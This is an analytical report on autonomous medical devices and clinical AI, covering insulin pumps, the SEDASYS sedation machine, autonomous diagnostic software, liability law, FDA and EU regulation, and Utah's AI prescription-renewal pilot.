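Falling back to preset flow rates protects a patient when the pump loses the sensor signal, but this fallback cannot work if the pump loses power. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of a phone app for Tandem's pump. The app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down early. The company had received 224 reports of injury.

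### Users who turned the automation off

The first commercial system of this kind in the United States, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, won approval in 2016 after a study with no control group. It adjusted the background flow of insulin but did not give correction doses automatically. Many users gave up on the automatic mode. Breton and Kovatchev describe a study by Berget and colleagues in which 92 children and young adults used the mode 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth. By then, 28 (30%) had stopped using it.

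*Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, reports that 33% of adults also stopped using the system within 12 months. Users complained about sensor errors, too many alarms, and the finger-prick tests needed to keep the sensor accurate. The pump had taken over many dosing decisions but created new work, and some people decided the exchange was not worth it.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that people with worse glucose control before they started tended to use the algorithm less, although they had more to gain. In one diverse group of adults, 31% never turned on the automatic mode. Some had trouble with insurance payments or supplies, so their reasons were not always about the software.

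Alarms also create a safety problem for people who keep the device. In a survey cited by *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly. Doctors have the same alert fatigue with drug warnings, but the person ignoring a glucose alarm may be asleep or at work. Even if a closed-loop device handles routine changes, someone must still respond when it fails.

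Later systems need less attention. The median Control-IQ user in Breton and Kovatchev's study left automatic dosing on 94.2% of the time. But the study included only people with at least 12 consecutive months of Control-IQ data, so it left out anyone who quit sooner. The same rule would have excluded many of the most dissatisfied 670G users from a study of that device.

### SEDASYS, approved and then abandoned

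SEDASYS was a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopy and endoscopy of the upper digestive tract. It used propofol, a fast-acting drug that can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high. Anaesthesia specialists normally give propofol, but Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Ethicon made the machine, wanted to let doctors and nurses without that training use the drug.

According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), a clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine gave a starting dose over three minutes, then the chosen rate. To test whether the patient was still responsive, the machine played a sound and vibrated a handset that the patient had to squeeze. It limited dose increases according to the response, and staff had to wait three minutes between increases.

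The machine could lower the propofol dose or stop the drug without a clinician's approval. When blood oxygen fell to 92%, it paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It kept giving the drug when blood pressure was too low, because a reflex unrelated to propofol might be the cause. This limit was sensible because the machine acted alone only on signs that pointed fairly clearly to too much sedation.

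However, staff could press a button to give an extra dose even when the patient had stopped breathing, although the machine warned them first. They gave at least one extra dose in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial, and these doses accounted for 27% of the propofol.

That trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to SEDASYS or to the usual sedative and opioid, which a nurse gave under a doctor's direction.

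| | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy patients whose oxygen fell below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Upper digestive tract patients whose oxygen did so | 12% | 17% |
| All patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

On the trial's main measure, which combined how far and for how long oxygen fell, SEDASYS was clearly better for colonoscopy but not for the other procedure. More SEDASYS patients were unintentionally put under deep sedation. That difference could be due to chance, but it worried the FDA because the staff might not know how to rescue such a patient. In *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), Johnson & Johnson advertised a reduction in the risks of oversedation. The claim is defensible for low oxygen, but the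 trial did not show a reduction in deep sedation.

An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to recommend approval with conditions. But the FDA rejected the machine the following year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection, arguing that safety data were lacking and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 but required special training, a staff member whose only duty was the sedation, and an anaesthesia provider immediately available. It also limited use to adults who were healthy or had only mild disease.

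Johnson & Johnson withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on its other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Gizmodo reported that only four hospitals were using it in mid-2015.

SEDASYS could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 to between $150 and $200 per procedure, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016), so on paper the price should not have been the obstacle. But a clinic would save that much only if it had been paying an anaesthesiologist for each procedure and could stop doing so. The FDA still required one to be nearby. A clinic where nurses already gave the older drugs had no such fee to save.

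Another explanation is that anaesthesiologists were protecting their own work. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* describes tremendous pushback from them over safety. They had a financial interest, but the FDA had independently found a safety problem in the trial data. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes the failure to this opposition, the small number of permitted procedures, and the machine's inability to raise the dose without a clinician.

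The narrow use was probably the main reason SEDASYS failed. In *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned before the launch that these examinations often require deep sedation and that the machine might raise costs. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* later listed the limit to moderate sedation and a dosing schedule too slow for short examinations among the reasons for the failure. Doctors in the trial had been much more satisfied with SEDASYS than with usual sedation, but usual sedation there meant a nurse giving older drugs. A hospital where anaesthesiologists already gave propofol would have compared SEDASYS with deeper sedation given by a specialist.

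SEDASYS was also recalled in May 2015, in the FDA's most serious class, because unapproved disinfecting methods had damaged its plastic (ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). The recall probably hurt sales, but it was unrelated to how the machine set doses.

### Software that issues the result itself

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic screen for this damage. A staff member photographs the eyes, and without a specialist reading the photographs first, the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

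Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures beat targets the researchers had set in advance, and the FDA authorised the software that year. Abràmoff had founded the company that made it, so the independent grading and advance targets are especially important.

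Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. With those accuracy figures, the software would refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease, so nearly half the referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral takes up an appointment, which is a much smaller harm than a needless shock. The 13 missed patients would be told to come back in a year, and some could lose vision before then. But patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination are better off on average.

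The trial measured accuracy, so it did not show that the software prevents blindness, which would depend on whether patients went to the specialist and got treatment. The trial also did not compare the software with a doctor examining the same patients.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has narrower authority. It won European approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports all the others. The developer can therefore choose a very cautious threshold, because an uncertain case takes a radiologist no more work than it did before.

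Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of letting software clear normal X-rays on its own, using X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software identified 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, about 8% of all the X-rays, so the saving in work would have been modest. Despite the high sensitivity, roughly one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, because it would also have cleared about 10 abnormal X-rays. Only one of those errors involved a critical finding, and radiologists' original reports had missed more abnormalities. In a screening population with fewer sick people, a smaller share of the "normal" reports would be wrong.

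### Conditions the machines shared

Seven conditions seem to make it easier to let a machine act. The five machines meet them to different degrees.

| Condition | ICD | Control-IQ | SEDASYS | IDx-DR | ChestLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: "normal" rules out many diseases |
| Quick, measurable feedback | Yes | Yes, though insulin acts slowly | Yes | No | No |
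| Little time for a human | Yes | Too many decisions, few of them urgent | No: staff were at the bedside | No | No |
| Bounded doses | Yes | Yes | Mostly: staff could add doses | Gives no treatment | Gives no treatment |
| Safe fallback | No: doing nothing may be fatal | Usually | Yes: stop the drug and alert staff | Yes: refer the patient | Yes: send to a radiologist |
| Trial before approval | Small early studies | Yes, randomised | Yes, randomised | Yes, for accuracy | Accuracy studies |
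| Named responsible party | Doctor who sets it | Prescriber and user, in part | Doctor in charge | Maker | Less clear |

A narrow task is the only one of these conditions that comes close to holding for every device. Lack of time is a strong reason to automate a defibrillator, but it doesn't explain why the two diagnostic programs act alone, since their diagnoses could wait for a specialist. Their main advantages are cost and access. Regulators could accept their autonomy because the programs do not treat anyone, and their most common mistake is to send a healthy person to a specialist.

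Quick feedback is the most important condition missing from the diagnostic programs. If Control-IQ gives slightly too little insulin, later glucose readings will show it and the pump can give more. If IDx-DR clears a diseased eye, the program gets no signal that it was wrong, and the clinic may not find out for a year. A clinic that relies on such software would need specialists to recheck a random sample of the cleared patients. AI prescription renewal has the same weakness, because a harmful renewal may not cause symptoms for weeks.

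The evidence before approval also varied. The FDA approved the first ICD in 1985, years before randomised trials showed that these devices prevent deaths. Its patients had already survived a cardiac arrest and were likely to have another, so going without the device was very dangerous. Control-IQ's patients already had treatment that worked fairly well, which makes a controlled trial more necessary. Responsibility for errors, the last condition, is the hardest to assess from a device's design. IDx-DR's maker accepted liability for the software's errors, but a doctor who programs an ICD does not control every fault in it.

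The conditions are not sufficient either. SEDASYS had quick feedback, dose limits, a fallback and a large randomised trial, yet few hospitals bought it. COMPAS, the program that recommended ventilator settings at LDS Hospital, had a narrow task and frequent measurements, but staff still made the changes themselves. The conditions may explain why a regulator would allow a machine to act, but not why hospitals would want it to.

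Studying only approved machines can also make the conditions look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 20 devices met all seven conditions, but 15 proved unsafe and failed in development, and only five reached patients. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that the conditions predict success, even though three-quarters of the devices that met them had failed. Including SEDASYS, which failed after approval, only partly corrects this bias because it is a single case and its failure was commercial. A fair test would also need to include devices that regulators refused and those that companies dropped before applying, but companies have little reason to publish those results.

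## Liability and regulation

The maker of IDx-DR took on legal responsibility for its software's mistakes, which is unusual. When software only gives advice, the doctor who acts on it usually carries most of the legal risk. In the United States, much advisory software is also exempt from medical device rules. Developers therefore have two legal reasons to let software recommend a treatment and leave the order to a doctor. Both reasons rest on the assumption that the doctor checks the recommendation.

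### Who is liable for bad advice

In a malpractice suit, a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused an injury. In a product liability suit, the patient sues the manufacturer and has to show that the product was defective, for example because of an unsafe design or a missing warning. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A developer can also argue that the software's advice reached the patient only through a trained doctor.

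*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, 2019) examines how malpractice law would apply to a doctor who follows or rejects an AI system's advice. In this analysis, the doctor's liability depends on whether the advice is right and whether it matches standard care.

| Advice and response | If the advice matches standard care | If the advice departs from standard care |
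|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Right advice, rejected | Injury and liability | Injury, but no liability |
| Wrong advice, followed | Injury, but no liability | Injury and liability |
| Wrong advice, rejected | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

A doctor is liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient is injured. Suppose a program recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients, and that dose is right for 80 while the usual dose is right for the other 20. If doctors follow the program, 20 patients are injured and have a good claim, whereas if doctors give everyone the usual dose, 80 are injured and none has a good claim. Patients do far better when doctors follow the program, but doctors are legally safer ignoring it. Price and colleagues concluded that a doctor's safest course was to use AI to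 confirm what she would have done anyway, but this wastes most of the value of a program that could improve on her decisions.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults each one of four short stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more leniently if she accepted advice to provide standard care than if she rejected it, but she gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to provide unusual care and providing standard care instead. The researchers inferred that liability law might discourage the use of AI less than lawyers feared. However, participants read the story alone, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors, and most real claims end before a jury hears them.

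Court records offer little guidance so far. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reviewed more than 800 injury cases about software and found few that involved AI, so they drew mostly on suits over older programs. Patients who sued developers often struggled to identify a specific design defect, and this will probably be harder with a model whose workings nobody can fully explain. There may also be more injuries than the court cases show, because a patient may never learn that software influenced her treatment.

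A developer's contract may also require the hospital to pay for claims arising from the developer's software, and Mello and Guha advised hospitals to negotiate these terms before they buy. They also recommended more caution with tools whose errors are likely, serious and hard for a person to catch. The difficulty of catching errors matters most for advisory software, because a doctor who cannot catch an error may still be held liable for it.

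### Why vendors keep weak alerts

Fear of lawsuits also helps explain why doctors see so many useless alerts. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2011) described in *Health Affairs* how vendors include too many drug interaction warnings because they worry about liability for leaving one out.

Showing too few alerts and showing too many have very different legal consequences. Suppose an alert appears 100,000 times a year, takes ten seconds to dismiss and prevents one injury. If the vendor removes it, the injured patient can point to the missing warning. If the vendor keeps it, doctors spend about 280 hours a year dismissing it and become less attentive to other alerts. Some patients may be harmed as a result, but none of them could easily prove that earlier alerts made the doctor miss a later one.

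Kesselheim and colleagues thought vendors exaggerated the legal danger and could offer fewer, more carefully chosen warnings without a high risk of litigation. They suggested stronger government regulation and expert guidelines on which warnings matter most. A vendor that followed an accepted list would have a better defence than one that had decided for itself which warnings to remove.

The article is a legal analysis, so it doesn't measure how much of the excess comes from fear of lawsuits. A vendor may also want its database to look more complete than a competitor's. But vendors have some choice, because commercial databases differ widely in how many interactions they class as major.

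### A developer that accepted liability

The company that makes IDx-DR accepted liability for wrong results when clinics use the software as its label instructs, and took out insurance to cover it. The clinic remains responsible for its own part, such as passing on a referral. This division is reasonable because the staff who photograph the eyes cannot judge the images, and holding them or the clinic's doctor responsible for the reading would punish people who could not have prevented the mistake.

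The company could accept this risk partly because the task was narrow and a trial had measured the software's accuracy. In the earlier example, the software missed 13 of the 100 people with eye disease among 1,000 tested. If, hypothetically, one in 500 of those missed patients won $500,000, the expected cost would be 13 × (1 ÷ 500) × $500,000 = $13,000, or $13 per test. An insurer would find this cost much harder to calculate for a model that answers any medical question, because the model's error rate varies by type of question.

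Accepting liability gives a developer a reason to find errors early, though it does not make a device accurate. It also gives patients someone to sue, which helps them only if the company or its insurer can pay.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has long favoured this arrangement. Under its 2019 policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures. Later AMA principles, covered by Imaging Technology News, called for limits on physicians' liability when they use AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the association released a framework in October 2026 on who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. Doctors have an interest in moving liability to developers, but their case is strong when the doctor could not have detected the error.

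### The exemption for software that a doctor can check

American device regulation has relied on the doctor as a safeguard since the 1980s. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* reports that a 1987 FDA draft policy, restated in 1989, exempted computer products that gave an "opportunity for competent human intervention" from the requirement to notify the agency before sale. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the agency's condition that the intervention come "before any impact on human health occurs". On the ten-level scale of automation, the exemption covered software up to level 5, where a human must approve each action. But developers did not have to show that doctors used the opportunity to intervene.

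Congress wrote a similar idea into law in the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out the four criteria. Software that meets all of them is not a medical device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a test or measuring device.
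2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The table applies these criteria to the kinds of software described earlier. The classifications are inferences from the guidance, and the FDA could classify a particular product differently.

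| Software | Likely status | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about warfarin and an antibiotic | Not a device | The FDA lists interaction warnings as an example, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Reminder about a vaccination | Not a device | The FDA lists reminders for preventive care |
| Diagnosis from an ECG | Device | The software analyses a signal |
| Prediction of sepsis | Device | The decision is too urgent for independent review |
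| Dosing software in an insulin pump | Device | The software analyses repeated sensor readings and acts on them |
| Treatment advice for patients | Device | The user is not a health professional |

In an early draft of its guidance, the FDA interpreted the fourth criterion strictly, requiring that the user be able to reach the same recommendation without relying mainly on the software. That standard works for McDonald's reminders, because any doctor, once reminded, can work out that a patient on a diuretic needs a potassium test. But it is a poor fit for machine learning, since the best reason to use a learned model is that it may find something the doctor would miss.

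### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA interpreted the exemption strictly in its 2022 guidance. It classified software as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke”*, this placed some predictive tools, whose status had been unclear, under device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute.

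In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN might have qualified for some of its patients, although a doctor treating suspected meningitis has little time to review a recommendation.

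Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA could have declared such software exempt but chose only not to enforce the rules, so it can change its mind later. They also found the new limits hard to apply. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event may escape enforcement, while software that predicts one within 24 hours remains a device, and developers have to guess where the line falls between the two. The agency issued the new version without asking for public comment.

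A more basic problem is that the guidance, as the National Law Review noted, does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. That is often the question the software answers. If a program recommends penicillin alone and half the specialists would add a second drug, as happened with one of MYCIN's meningitis cases, the developer may sincerely believe that only one choice was appropriate.

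Allowing software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options also makes bad advice easier to follow, because a doctor can agree without comparing alternatives. The FDA had a good reason to drop the strict rule, since a list padded with poor options to satisfy a regulator would waste the doctor's time and might hide the best option. But the agency now depends more heavily on doctors to notice when the single recommendation is wrong.

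### Four levels of activity

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. It proposes to judge the risk of each function by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, and by the function's level of activity. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four levels of activity.

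| Level of activity | What the software does | Rough place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | Gives information, such as a risk score for future heart disease | 2 or below |
| Action-directing | Urges a particular action, such as going to an emergency department | 4 |
| Action-taking with professional supervision | Prescribes a drug or starts a set of orders under a clinician's supervision | 5 to 7, depending on when the clinician checks |
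| Fully autonomous | Does the same without supervision | 7 to 10 |

The comparison with the older scale is approximate, but it shows that "supervision" is ambiguous. The word could mean that a doctor approves each prescription in advance or that she looks at a sample of them the following week, and these protect the patient very differently.

The second scale keeps the first from dominating the risk rating. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would be less risky than autonomously treating a stroke with clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding. Advice can also be dangerous. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA rates advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin as high in risk, even though a person gives the injection.

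The paper also defines advice differently from the Cures Act criteria, which depend on what the developer intends. It gives more weight to what the output is likely to make people do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that output can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA also wants to consider how a long conversation can drift from general information to instructions.

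*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the activity scale as based on the idea that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more probable. That is often true, but it depends on the reviewer. The physicians who used CORA would have made fewer mistakes if they had accepted all of its answers, and the children in Pittsburgh may have suffered because a person had to enter every order. A regulator who assumes that supervision always lowers risk could approve a supervised system that does more harm than an autonomous one.

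The FDA compares devices being tested before sale to doctors in training. A developer would first test the finished product on standard tasks, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, such as a shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the developer monitored the product closely afterwards.

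Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this trade because early studies can bankrupt a company and cannot reveal every failure. Both points are fair, though the trade would also save its clients money. Lenz is more doubtful because the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

Monitoring can also miss many harmful decisions. If 1 in 1,000 decisions is harmful and clinicians check a random 1,000 out of 100,000, about 100 patients receive a harmful decision, and there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of those decisions. This kind of monitoring suits a system with frequent, minor errors better than one with rare, fatal ones.

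### The FDA's questions about agents

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out several steps, so a mistake in the first step can affect all the others before anyone checks the result. The FDA asks whether long chains of action, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for more testing or oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics lists skills the agency might test, including recognising when a tool has failed and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

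Many agents would fall outside these rules. Hall Render says that agents used for care coordination, documentation or patient outreach may not count as devices, but that an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice, because an agent that only schedules appointments can still harm a patient by booking an urgent case for next month.

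Even an agent that satisfied the FDA might not be allowed to prescribe, because state licensing laws determine who may do so. Utah waived some of those rules for its pilots.

The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to act on its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but did not issue key guidance until years later. It adds that the new paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, or how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require.

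There is little precedent for regulating generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for decisions under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ on whether such a model counts as the regulated part. The design is sensible because the developer can test a fixed protocol far more thoroughly than an open-ended conversation.

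### What doctors and business asked for

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard for judging them.

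The Chamber also warned against sharp boundaries, because companies might design products to fall just below a cutoff instead of making them safer. This is a good argument, but it applies equally to the existing exemption, where a small change can take a product from full regulation to none. Yet the Chamber asked the FDA to apply that exemption first and use the new scales only for products that don't qualify for it. The Chamber's members include device makers and AI model developers, who benefit from the exemption.

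The Chamber also objected to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It argued that the FDA should consider how the output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. A tool that prepares questions for the next appointment does carry less risk than one that recommends changing a dose tonight. But patients have less knowledge to help them spot a mistake, so the default is reasonable unless a developer can show that something else will catch it.

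The AMA called for oversight that matches the risk. In a separate framework on agents, it held that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Both the AMA and the Chamber therefore accept that regulation should grow stricter as risk increases. The Chamber is more worried about rules that delay useful products, while the AMA is more worried about software that gains authority before anyone has tested it.

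### Europe's wider net

European law treats more advisory software as a medical device than US law does. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's highest court held in *SNITEM and Philips France* that software may qualify if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. Software that warns about an interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic could therefore be a device in France but not in the United States. Under the EU's Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause death or a serious deterioration in health.

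The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI that needs outside assessment as a medical device. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements go further than the Cures Act criteria because they cover the reviewer's training and authority as well as the information she sees.

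The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed removing medical devices from the group to which the rules apply directly, which would leave much of the detail to device law.

The new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly includes software and AI. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

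The directive also does not reduce a developer's liability to the patient when someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. This weakens one of the main legal advantages of software that only advises, because the developer can no longer rely on the doctor's failure to catch an error as a defence. But a wrong recommendation is not necessarily a defect. A program that is right 98% of the time may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and patients harmed by its wrong recommendations might then have no claim against the developer.

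### Whether a right to review leads to real review

The American exemption assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely mainly on the software. The FDA doubts this when time is short, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. For other decisions, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it works, how they tested it and what patient information it lacks. Developers may in some cases need to test whether users can understand this explanation, but no general rule requires them to measure whether doctors catch the software's mistakes.

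The experiments described earlier give little reason for confidence that doctors will catch a system's errors. Physicians who could read CORA's sources corrected only about a third of its wrong answers. Swedish doctors did better with false ECG diagnoses in real practice, but they still missed many that they were free to reject.

Language models make review harder. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a legal analysis of AI in misdiagnosis, argues that they fail the fourth criterion because a doctor cannot inspect the calculation that produced the answer. A model's explanation is another output and may not describe that calculation. A citation can be false or point to a real source that doesn't support the claim.

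The first part of this argument would also rule out relying on a colleague's advice. A doctor cannot inspect a colleague's brain either, but she can ask for reasons and compare them with the patient's test results. She needs evidence that she can check without trusting the model, and a genuine citation provides some. The point about citations is more serious in practice, because checking them takes time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and gets three recommendations for each would need two hours a day to spend two minutes checking each recommendation.

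The exemption is most worrying because it removes other safeguards. Suppose an exempt program gives wrong advice in 5% of cases and doctors correct 34% of its errors, as they did with CORA. Even if they never change a right answer to a wrong one, 3.3% of decisions will still be wrong. A program that acts alone, but whose developer had to prove a 2% error rate before selling it, would make fewer mistakes. The law would regulate only the second program as a device.

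Regulators could measure how well review works by asking developers to run trials in which practising doctors check recommendations that include planted errors. Developers would report how many errors the doctors corrected, how many right recommendations they changed for the worse, and how long checking took. A trial would cost more than writing a label and would be excessive for a vaccination reminder. But for a program that recommends a single treatment for a serious disease, it would test the exemption's assumption that review works.

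## State pilots of AI prescribing in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A physician still has to approve each renewal, but the state plans to drop that step if the results are good enough. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also runs a health chatbot and offers video visits with doctors.

Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so Doctronic needed a waiver. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists Doctronic's exceptions to the laws on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, but patients keep their right to sue.

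### What the AI asks and checks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs.
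3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new health problems. It also asks about her other medicines and any laboratory tests she should have had.
4. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a notice that it came from an AI system.

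The AI may renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose, from a list of about 190 common medications. It may not renew controlled drugs. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

The main gap is in the patient's medical history. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not laboratory results, doctors' notes or new diagnoses. If a patient's kidneys are getting worse and she doesn't know it, neither the database nor the chatbot's questions would reveal that her usual dose has become too high.

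The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the full record or, failing that, a free video visit (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). It decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of the people who most needed the service might lose it. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients refuse. It also noted that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can give some emergency refills from the dispensing history alone.

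That comparison is fair, although the officials conceded that a full history matters most in long-term illness. They also cited the physician's review of every renewal in the first phase. That argument is weaker because the physician works mainly from what the AI has gathered, and the later phases no longer require her approval.

The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for some drugs. For example, the AI would ask patients about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners and pass any positive answer to a physician. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal. The drug list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the first version was probably too broad. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

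### From approval to sampling

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy, in every case |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | After it goes to the pharmacy, in every case |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, in a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

Phase 1 requires prior approval, while phases 2 and 3 rely on later review. The AI has the same authority in phases 2 and 3, but a physician is much less likely to see any particular mistake in phase 3 than in phase 2.

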